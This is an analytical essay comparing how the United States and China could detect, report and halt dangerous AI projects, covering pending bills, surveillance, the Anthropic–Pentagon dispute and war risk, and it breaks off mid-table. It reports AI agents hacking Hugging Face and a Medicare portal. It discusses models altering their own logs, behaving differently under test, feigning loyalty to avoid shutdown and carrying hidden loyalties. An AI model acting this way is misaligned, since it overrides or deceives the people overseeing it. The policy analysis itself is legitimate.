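| Bill | Who would test models | Main power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Block unsafe models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |
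| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse approval, without which a company can't release a model | The licence applies only at release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would help most with the research model in the example, because the evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. But if the bill became law in January 2027, most of its other measures would not take effect until July 2028, and Anthropic expects transformative AI in 2028.

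The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. The original version would have let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. The bill's Republican co-author has not formally joined the revised version.

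A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As written, the bill might not apply to another incident like the one that prompted it, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

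Democrats take control of Congress in January, and many of them have promised to investigate AI companies. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still expects them to struggle, because Congress is slow and Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so they would need the votes of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

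### How a warning gets out of an American company

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made it public, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency on its own. The direct damage was small, but a more capable agent could have done much more in those three months, and the government would not have known to look for it.

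The delay is especially worrying because OpenAI had good reason to be candid by then. Its break-in at Hugging Face had become public in July, and Congress was already discussing incident reporting. Companies in the United States can choose when to tell a foreign victim, and if they wait too long, the victim's government cannot halt an American project.

The week Albanese spoke, the American government also limited one source of outside scrutiny by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard reports that British officials played down the effect. The request only delays British testing, and there may be security reasons for reviewing a powerful model before it goes abroad. Still, the institute is the world's best-funded government testing body, and a second team that looks early is more likely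 to find something the first one missed.

American employees have more freedom to warn of danger. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". California's law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. A federal version is still a proposal. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have made protection against retaliation a national standard, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

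Whistleblowers can report only what they see, and most staff don't work with the most sensitive models. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access like an employee's. They would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, check whether it kept its safety promises, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators whatever its competitors did. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, wants to require independent monitors at every company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

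Embedded evaluators could have shortened the delay in the Medicare case if they had been free to tell someone outside the company. Under a voluntary scheme, the company can narrow or end their access. Evaluators also face a technical problem that no law can solve. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

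### How officials in China have hidden bad news

A Chinese engineer who found the same warning sign could tell a manager or write privately to the authorities. Telling the public would be much riskier. On December 30, 2019, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat group about patients with a SARS-like disease, later named Covid-19. Police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours.

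The early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic are a good test of the reporting step because China had prepared for reporting outbreaks. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, it built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing, so that local officials could not interfere. But officials in Wuhan told hospitals to clear such reports with them first. For nearly two weeks in January, during important local political meetings, the city reported hardly any new cases. Beijing also withheld information after it knew more, and the public did not hear that the virus was spreading between people until January 20.

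Three days later the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. Chinese officials were slow to admit the danger and then very fast to act on it. Many people died because of those lost weeks, and a similar delay with an AI that could copy itself might leave officials no chance to act.

The pattern predates Covid-19. In 2008 the dairy company Sanlu told city officials that its baby milk powder was contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical. The officials withheld the news for more than a month, during which Beijing hosted the Olympic Games. Sanlu's partner in New Zealand eventually told its own government, which told China's central government. About 300,000 babies fell ill and six died. As with Hugging Face, someone outside the company and the country's chain of command had to raise the alarm, and a secret AI project might not have a foreign partner to do so.

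Chinese local governments may also have money at stake. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese leadership, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that local governments borrow to invest in start-ups, including AI companies. He puts their debts at 120% to 140% of China's annual output. An official who reported a danger at a local AI company might therefore put his own government's investment at risk.

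Since early 2025, American companies, employees and victims have disclosed one AI incident after another. Chinese developers have described bad behaviour in their technical papers, but no comparable series of public incident reports has come out of China. One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that Chinese censorship would hide warning signs, and cited Covid-19. Another replied that leading developers are "equally opaque" because they publish little anywhere. That reply was reasonable in early 2025, but the American disclosures have made it less convincing.

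### Whether officials would understand

A report of danger helps only if the person who reads it believes it. Some officials in Trump's administration want stronger safety measures, while others fear that regulation would slow innovation. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* describes his June order as largely toothless. If a report reached CAISI, its staff would probably understand it, because they test frontier models themselves, but they would then have to persuade a president who has called the danger a hoax.

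In China, AI falls under the Party's leading group on cybersecurity. Shih expects the group to keep that responsibility because the Party cares most about the security side of AI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang is in charge. His technical training is in metal forging, but Shih would still put him in the top quarter of China's senior leaders for this job. Shih says some senior leaders hold their positions because Xi Jinping trusts them, and that Xi may trust them because they are not very good and depend on him.

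The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published a warning about an intelligence explosion in November, so Chinese leaders have at least encountered the idea, as American leaders have. Neither country has shown that its leader would recognise an ambiguous warning sign, such as a model that behaved differently whenever it seemed to detect a test. An American president would hear more conflicting advice from outside the government than China's leader would, which might correct a mistake or give him an excuse to do nothing.

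### A party afraid of losing power

The best argument for trusting Beijing to stop a dangerous project comes from Shih. He thinks the Party is afraid that someone, perhaps one of its own members, will use AI to take its power, so it wants to be able to stop everything if necessary. As evidence he cites a speech at Davos in which Ding said that China couldn't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expects the Party to place people who can shut AI systems down in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has someone who can do this, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can.

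Even a Chinese ruler who cares only about staying in power has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, so the argument doesn't depend on Chinese leaders being benevolent. American companies, by contrast, mostly build as fast as they can, and an American president who leaves them alone doesn't fear that one of them will overthrow him.

But when Patel asked what would make the people at DeepSeek shut down an AI system, Shih's example was AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than the censors could remove it. A censor can recognise that material in seconds, but may have no idea what to make of a research model that has altered its own logs. China may have given people the power to stop a project without teaching them which dangers should make them use it.

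An AI that wanted to avoid being stopped would also have reason to seem loyal, because open defiance would alarm the Party at once. If it followed the Party line and produced excellent research, it might become the system Party leaders trusted most. Their fear of rivals would not help them much in detecting the deception, and could even hurt if they came to rely on the AI to watch people they trusted less.

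Patel also pointed out that officials welcomed DeepSeek's success enthusiastically and urged companies to adopt its models quickly. Shih agreed that the Party would invest heavily in AI. He sees no contradiction, since a government can want both faster AI development and better ways to slow or stop it. The Party's willingness to stop a project would be tested when doing so meant letting the United States overtake China.

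### What the technology crackdown showed

The Party can act abruptly, as it did in its campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022. In November 2020 regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, the financial company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to start. Ma had criticised regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on June 30, 2021, and by July 4 regulators had ordered app stores to remove its main app. In July the government also banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which wiped out most of a large industry.

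Beijing stopped Ant without a new law, and neither investors nor courts could prevent it. No American government has done anything like this to its technology companies. If Chinese leaders decided that an AI project threatened them, they could almost certainly end it within days.

The campaign is weaker evidence that Chinese officials would notice a dangerous AI project in time. Ant's share sale and Didi's app were public, while a model running inside a data centre would be much harder to spot. Officials also let both companies grow for years before acting, and they were worried about debt, data and the influence of rich businessmen, not about what a technology might do by itself.

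The crackdown also didn't make Beijing more cautious about AI. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whose work Abiri cites, argues that the government used it to push big technology companies towards core technologies, including AI. Officials relaxed the campaign in 2022 as the economy weakened, which fits Singer and Sheehan's view that the Party tightens control when it feels strong. The Party might therefore slow AI development readily if China had a comfortable lead, but hesitate if the lead was only a few weeks.

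### Whether Washington could halt an American project

The Commerce Department's June order, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers, shows that Washington can act quickly without a new law. But the order used an export rule, which controls foreigners' access and was not designed for a model that had become dangerous to everyone. Under that rule, Anthropic's American staff could presumably have continued their research.

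American courts gave Anthropic some protection in its dispute with the Pentagon. Such protection is valuable if officials punish a company for political reasons, but a company with good lawyers could also use it to delay a justified halt. If AI were improving itself, a two-week delay might matter a great deal.

Fear of financial losses would also slow a US decision to stop a project. Trump sees the industry as an engine of the stock market, according to the Associated Press, and ordering a leading company to stop would probably cause a crash. Chinese leaders also care about growth, but they accepted large losses for shareholders during the technology crackdown.

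In March 2019, both governments had to decide whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. One had crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, less than five months after another crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day, before any other country. The United States waited until March 13, after most of the world had acted. American regulators had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification. The regulators' own analysis after the first crash had suggested that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the aircraft.

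Grounding an American aircraft was easier for China than halting a world-leading Chinese AI project would be. China's handling of the contaminated milk is a better guide to how it treats its own companies. The American failure is the closer parallel, because Washington relied on a national champion to check itself, as it is doing now under the accord.

### Comparing the whole chain

The chance that a warning leads to a halt is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. The figures in this table are invented but follow the pattern of the evidence.

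| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the danger | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A report reaches an official | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The official understands it | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Someone orders a halt in time | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The two countries have almost the same estimated chance of seeing a danger and stopping the project, but their main weaknesses differ. The United States would gain most from a power to stop dangerous work. Doubling the chance of a halt would raise its figure to 17%, whereas the figure would rise only to about 11% if American companies noticed every danger. China would gain most from protecting people who report bad news. Doubling the chance that an honest report reached an official would raise its figure to 19%, whereas making a halt certain would raise it only to 12%.

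Most dangers would probably give more than one warning. With five independent warnings, the chance that at least one leads to a halt is about 36% in the United States and 40% in China. Real warnings aren't independent, because a leader who dismisses the first may dismiss the rest, and an official who hid one has a reason to hide the next. The American system also has an advantage with repeated warnings that isn't included in the table. Journalists and members of Congress can connect small incidents over several months, and voters can replace officials who ignored them. The bills of 2026 resulted from that process. In China, only people inside the system could connect the incidents, and only if they heard about them.

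The United States would therefore be better placed to handle a danger that grew slowly and visibly, provided Congress acted in time, while China would be better placed to handle a sudden and obvious emergency. The most worrying case is a model that hides its aims. Handling that depends mostly on the first two steps, where the American system is better, though the Medicare breach shows that it is still far from good.

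Secrecy could remove much of the American advantage in oversight. If the US government took over the leading companies and ran transformative AI as a military project, staff would need permission to speak, journalists would learn little, and outside evaluators might lose their access. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from nearly all of Congress. Such a project would have the same reporting problems as a Chinese one, and whether anyone could stop it would depend largely on the president who had ordered it.

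## What each state could do with an AI it controls

A country could keep transformative AI under control and still do terrible things with it. Many people who oppose a Chinese lead fear such misuse more than an accident, because the Chinese Communist Party could use obedient AI to make its rule permanent. An American president or company might try something similar.

### Why rulers have needed people

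A government that rules by force needs people to watch the population, decide who is a threat, and make the arrests. Any of them can refuse, warn the victims, do the job badly or change sides. Anthropic bases much of its case for an American lead on the possibility that AI could do their work.

In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and perhaps twice as many informers, together roughly one for every 60 people in the country, but the government still fell. On October 9 the security forces let about 70,000 people march through Leipzig, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. Refusing to use force doesn't always work, though. In May of that year, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Party jailed him, and other officers obeyed.

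If a crackdown needs ten commanders and each has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With obedient machines in their place, it would be close to 100%. The real difference could be larger, because one officer's refusal encourages others.

Replacing soldiers and police with AI would not be enough to make a regime permanent, because the people who overthrow dictators are mostly those close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32.

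Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, made up of 1.4 points from insiders, 0.3 from uprisings and 0.3 from everything else. Its chance of lasting 50 years is then 36%. If AI ended the risk of uprisings, that chance would rise only to 42%, but if AI also ended the risk from insiders, it would rise to 86%. A ruler who wanted permanent power would therefore have to use AI on his own generals and officials as well as on the public.

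### What China already automates

China has gone furthest in automating surveillance. Its police long collected far more data than they could process, according to the newsletter netaskari. Local authorities are now adding computer vision and language models to millions of old cameras, according to The Decoder, which cites a Financial Times review of procurement documents. They want to predict unrest and identify suspects. China Media Project (2026) describes a patent for a system that combines sound sensors, cameras and official reports to alert police as soon as an incident starts to develop. Institutions across China have proposed variations on it, though a patent doesn't show that a system works.

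Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. Its internal documents leaked in September 2025. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines them and describes a system that combined each person's internet traffic, location and social ties in a single profile. Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could use such data to predict what people they considered "harmful" would do next, and with whom.

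Outsiders don't know how accurate these predictions are, but even a good system would flag most people by mistake. Suppose one adult in 10,000 is planning a protest, and the system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a billion adults, it would flag 90,000 real organisers and about 10 million other people. Police officers could never follow up that many leads, but AI might be able to.

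China has also begun to automate judgement in criminal cases. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes Shanghai's 206 System, which advises police, prosecutors and judges on whom to arrest and detain. Two academics with inside access found that it weighs more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Defendants learn what it recommended but not how it reached the recommendation. China's Supreme People's Court says that AI will never make rulings, but a human judge may be a weak safeguard, because judges answer to the Party and Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

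People still do most of the coercing in China. When Hangzhou's system recognised a fugitive on the street in a case that police publicised in 2020, officers had to go and arrest him, which took 17 minutes. AI now does much of the work of online censorship, but Ryan and colleagues found from more than 100 job advertisements that it still needs human reviewers to make political and cultural judgements. AI has reduced the number of people China needs for this work but is far from replacing them all.

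### Xinjiang and the export of surveillance

The Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, have suffered the most. Police there used a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate and detain. Early versions mistakenly marked some people as high-risk. Officers could still have refused to act on the results, but they had orders to follow the program without question instead of judging for themselves.

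Signs of a person's ethnic identity can trigger an alert, according to the research group C4ADS, and people rated high-risk can face interrogation, forced labour or detention. A regulation that took effect in March 2026 requires the use of AI to monitor information flows in Xinjiang, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China. The Chinese government is also developing models to monitor speech and writing in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. There is little commercial demand for such models, so the state supports them.

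American companies helped to build this system. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that they had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies over 25 years. Some of it helped the authorities to track and grade nearly every Uyghur in Xinjiang. C4ADS (2026) found a 2024 contract to supply a vocational school there with American processors and graphics cards, which are used to track students' movements, meals and compliance with curfews. Export controls did not cover these chips because they were not powerful enough.

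Chinese companies also sell surveillance tools abroad. Geedge's documents show exports to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. They don't show that anyone in China has secret access to the data those systems collect, though Benson and Goldstein consider such access a risk.

None of this required China to lead in AI. A government can spy on its own people with a model that is months behind the best. A shortage of chips did hold Geedge back. In 2024 its researchers complained of "GPU limitations" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI) and turned to simpler methods. An American lead would therefore do little for people in China unless it came with tight chip controls. It could do more for people elsewhere, by making it harder for the Party to extend its power over them.

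### Surveillance in the United States

The American government could build profiles much like Geedge's. According to Tom's Hardware, Amodei has pointed out that, without a warrant, the government can buy data about ordinary Americans from data brokers and use AI to combine it into a profile of each person.

In the United States, immigration enforcement comes closest so far. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded the software company Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which helps officials choose whom to deport and keep track of who has left. ICE agents also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to compare a stranger's face with photographs in government databases. The State Department has used AI to search foreign students' social media for posts that appeared to support Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas.

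Ryan and colleagues argue that AI harms people in democracies mostly through neglect, while China uses it to harm people deliberately. Their claim fits many American cases, such as software for predicting reoffending that turned out to be biased against Black defendants. It fits immigration enforcement less well, because the government chose its targets deliberately.

Americans and foreign residents of the United States do have protections that Uyghurs lack. Journalists uncovered these systems, and people can challenge how officials use them. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. But these protections are much weaker for people outside the country. Even Anthropic's limits on the military's use of its AI ruled out mass surveillance of Americans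 but not of foreigners.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Hegseth and President Trump announced they would remove the company from the government's supply chain, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk.

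The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge its designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on August 27. She found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", as Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports. The law in that case applies only if there is a risk of sabotage by an adversary, and Lin also held that enforcing contract terms in good faith is not such a risk.

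The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that, whatever its motives, Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, and the first President Bush had appointed the dissenter (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude once it was in use (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

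A soldier can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system will do so only if someone has trained it to. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat that training as a security risk, and developers who want military contracts will have a reason to leave it out. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials warned that the ruling would let governments punish "any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

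The government also has reason to worry that a company able to build its own limits into a military system could build in loyalty to itself, and nobody elected Amodei. But the Pentagon has accepted similar limits from a competitor. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon objected only to the limits.

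Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. No Chinese developer is known to have sued its defence ministry over the use of AI. But the most important legal question in Anthropic's case is still open nine months after the designation, and AI that improved itself quickly could change a great deal in that time.

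### How a few Americans could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. Someone with access to the training process, such as a company executive, could give models a secret loyalty that would persist after the army and government adopted them. Or a small group could have sole access to the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design.

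American checks on power, like revolts against dictators, depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. When Trump tried to overturn his election defeat in 2020, Georgia's secretary of state refused to "find" votes for him, senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign, and Vice President Mike Pence refused to reject electoral votes. Federal courts also depend on cooperation, because the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

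Some of these checks would survive better than others. State officials run American elections and don't take orders from the president, so replacing federal employees with AI wouldn't give him control of the vote count. But it could give him control of troops, prosecutors and surveillance, which he could use against those officials. A law that required military and police AI to refuse illegal orders would help, provided outsiders could check the AI's training for hidden loyalties, but the appeals court's ruling works against this kind of safeguard.

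Competition between companies is another check. If several had models of similar ability, one could use its AI to look for secret loyalties in another's. The check would disappear if one company pulled far ahead, or if the government brought them all under a single project. A company acting alone would find it harder to take power than a president would, because the government could seize its data centres or cut off their electricity. An alliance between a company and a president would be more dangerous than either acting alone.

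Some leaders of AI and defence companies already have official roles. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future weapons and technology, with Elon Musk as one of its leaders. Three watchdog groups sued for access to its meetings and records. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on November 23 a judge called the panel's work "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. Giving advice is very different from seizing power, but the same secrecy would make it hard to notice someone giving a military AI system a hidden loyalty.

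### Whether a secure Party would repress less

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney (2025), who works on international AI governance, argues that life might be tolerable if the Chinese Communist Party won. A government represses people partly because it fears them. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the Party, its leaders would have less to fear from protests and criticism. Small drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so there would be less reason to police what people said. Superintelligence could also make central planning work well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign that led to a famine.

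China's history gives this some support, since the Party represses ordinary people much less than it did under Mao, although its hold on power is secure. But Delaney has doubts, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed even when firmly in control, and freedom of speech is worth less if speaking can't change anything. He expects somewhat more personal freedom than in China today, but without much confidence.

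AI would also reduce the resources needed for repression, which works against the argument. Repression would fall only if the threat to the ruler shrank faster than the resources needed to deal with it. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 200 units, and watching a certain group takes 1 unit of resources and reduces his chance of losing power by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 2 units to him, so he watches the group. If AI made him so secure that watching the group reduced the risk by only a tenth of a point, the reduction would be worth 0.2 units, and he would stop if watching still took 1 unit. But if AI also cut the resources needed to 0.05 units, he would continue.

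Delaney's main objection to a future under the Party is that moral progress would probably stop. Over the past few centuries, people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. Delaney thinks most of this change began in the West, and that open societies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. Without further moral progress, a pleasant future could still miss most of the good it might have contained. He blames China's political system, not Chinese culture, and points out that Taiwan has become much more liberal. He is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by his own values, but unsure by how much.

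### Replies to Delaney

The writer and computer scientist Wei Dai replied that the West also has more people with moral views that Delaney would hate, such as that some people deserve eternal punishment. He doubted that Western government would survive AGI and feared that Western subcultures would break away and run powerful AI by their own rules. He was torn, but thought he might slightly prefer a future under the Party despite his family's history with it. He considered both futures extremely risky.

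David Althaus presented a survey in which about 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently supported creating a system of eternal, unbearable suffering for people who deserved it, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans. Wei Dai was sceptical because so many participants had failed the attention checks, leaving only 1,084 of 2,980. He suspected that the remaining Chinese answers were still less careful than the American ones. Clare Diane, who worked on the analysis, answered that the main results held even without the checks. The survey is a reason to doubt Wei Dai's first point, but a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence of what either country's leaders would do.

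Joseph Chu argued that a party that still calls itself communist might share the wealth from AI more equally than the owners of American AI companies would. Delaney worried that a state would neglect people whose work it no longer needed unless they had political power, which requires democracy. Xi Jinping's record partly supports that worry. He has campaigned against inequality, but a commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* pointed out that he also opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers investing in industry to helping consumers. The same commenter thought American politics could change quickly if AI took most people's jobs, because voters can change course every few years.

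Another reader found Delaney's view of China too static, since the outlook of its leaders had changed several times in a century. Delaney answered that superintelligence could let whoever was in power make their values permanent. That is a good answer, but it applies to American leaders too. Kevin Xia asked whether the United States would remain a liberal democracy once it had AGI, and Delaney agreed there was a very real risk that it would not. He still thought the United States was a better bet than China, which was already autocratic.

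### Whom the rest of the world trusts

Most people who would live under an AI controlled by the United States or China are citizens of neither country. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of adults in 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27% trusted China, and 53% trusted the European Union, which has no developer in contention to reach transformative AI first.

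A broader question produced the opposite ranking. The Alliance of Democracies, a Danish foundation, surveyed more than 111,000 people in 100 countries in April 2025. Positive views of China exceeded negative views by 14 percentage points. For the United States, negative views exceeded positive views by five points, whereas a year earlier positive views had been ahead by 22. The survey took place just after Trump had announced tariffs on most of the world, so the results may partly reflect anger at that policy.

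Neither survey covered superintelligence, and public opinion is a poor guide to what a government would do with it. But the results weaken the idea that the rest of the world wants the United States to develop it first. Opinion of the United States also fell by 27 points in a year, a reminder that its leaders change and that an American lead would give control of the technology to whoever was president at the time.

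### What the American case depends on

The strongest argument for an American lead is that China's government could more easily use AI to make its rule permanent. China already has a single ruling party, courts that answer to it, and police who are feeding data about the whole population into AI. Obedient AI would strengthen that system. An American leader seeking permanent rule would first have to defeat courts, state governments, journalists and rival companies.

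That advantage depends on the AI staying under control, since it would hardly matter who built a system that nobody could control. It also depends on the lead lasting. If a Chinese developer caught up six months later, the Party could still use its AI at home and sell it abroad, unless the Americans had used those months to gain lasting influence over what China did. Finally, it depends on American institutions surviving when a few people control such a powerful tool.

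Suppose permanent rule by a small group would halve the future's value in either country, and that its probability is 80% if China leads and 20% if the United States does. An American lead is then better by 30% of the future's value. If AI weakens American institutions enough to raise the probability there to 50%, the advantage falls to 15%. It falls further to about 7.5% if the lead has only an even chance of lasting long enough to matter, and to about 5% if there is also only a 70% chance that the AI stays under control.

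These numbers are made up, and someone more optimistic about American institutions would estimate a larger advantage from an American lead. But with these figures, securing that lead would not be worth it if it raised the chance of losing control by about seven percentage points. Arepo, another of Delaney's commenters, made the same point without numbers, arguing that even if China's government is worse for people's welfare than most liberal democracies, the tension created by trying to keep it from winning may do more harm than good.

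## War, first access and agreements between the two powers

A country that leads in AI finds out first what the newest models can do, including what they could do to a rival. Its government can share that knowledge, keep it secret or use it. The rival has to guess which, and a wrong guess could help start a war.

### What the leader's government learns first

Selected organisations began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 and could find and repair flaws in their software before most hackers had a comparable tool. Z.ai said in August that it had matched the model's ability. If that is right, organisations that Anthropic and Washington trusted had the ability to themselves for about four months.

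On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies say they told the US government first, are withholding their methods, and believe the public faces no immediate threat. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer encryption. The Record reported that American officials had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency.

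A weakness in encryption can stay useful for longer than a software flaw, which loses most of its value once people install the fix. Intelligence agencies record messages they can't read and keep them in case they later learn how, and better encryption protects only what people send after they adopt it. Even a short head start could therefore let a country read a rival's old secrets. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether that would work in this case.

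If Chinese companies had made these discoveries, Beijing would probably have heard first, and everyone else later and in less detail. This is an inference from Chinese law and one well-known case. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used on servers worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. In December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told officials promptly.

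If a Chinese company had built Mythos, it could legally have warned Mozilla about the flaws in Firefox, though after Alibaba's experience it would probably have told the ministry first. It would have had trouble giving foreign security companies early access, as Anthropic did with its partners. Flaws in a widely used cryptographic algorithm would have been harder to disclose, because such an algorithm has no single maker to warn.

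American agencies keep software flaws secret too. The NSA used one in Microsoft Windows for about five years before someone stole and published the tool that exploited it. North Korean hackers then built the tool into WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. But American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can tell the public about the flaws they find even if the government would prefer silence. First access by the United States is therefore better for its allies and for most users of American software, though a Chinese official would disagree.

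### How an expected advantage could lead to war

Beijing can't tell from the December announcement whether American agencies have already been reading its messages. Rendall and colleagues describe how such uncertainty could lead to war. After a secret cyberattack, one side might enter a confrontation without knowing its systems were compromised, and both sides might expect to win. AI makes such mistakes more likely because it is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong.

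Two countries could also fight even if both judged the current balance of power correctly, as the political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995. War destroys things both sides value, so they should normally prefer a bargain that reflects who would win. But if one side will soon be much stronger, it can't credibly promise to honour today's bargain later.

Suppose everything the follower has at stake is worth 1. Let w be its chance of winning a war today, d the damage the war would do to it, and f the share it expects to keep if it waits. War is tempting if

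w − d > f

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | w | d | Fight now (w − d) | Wait (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
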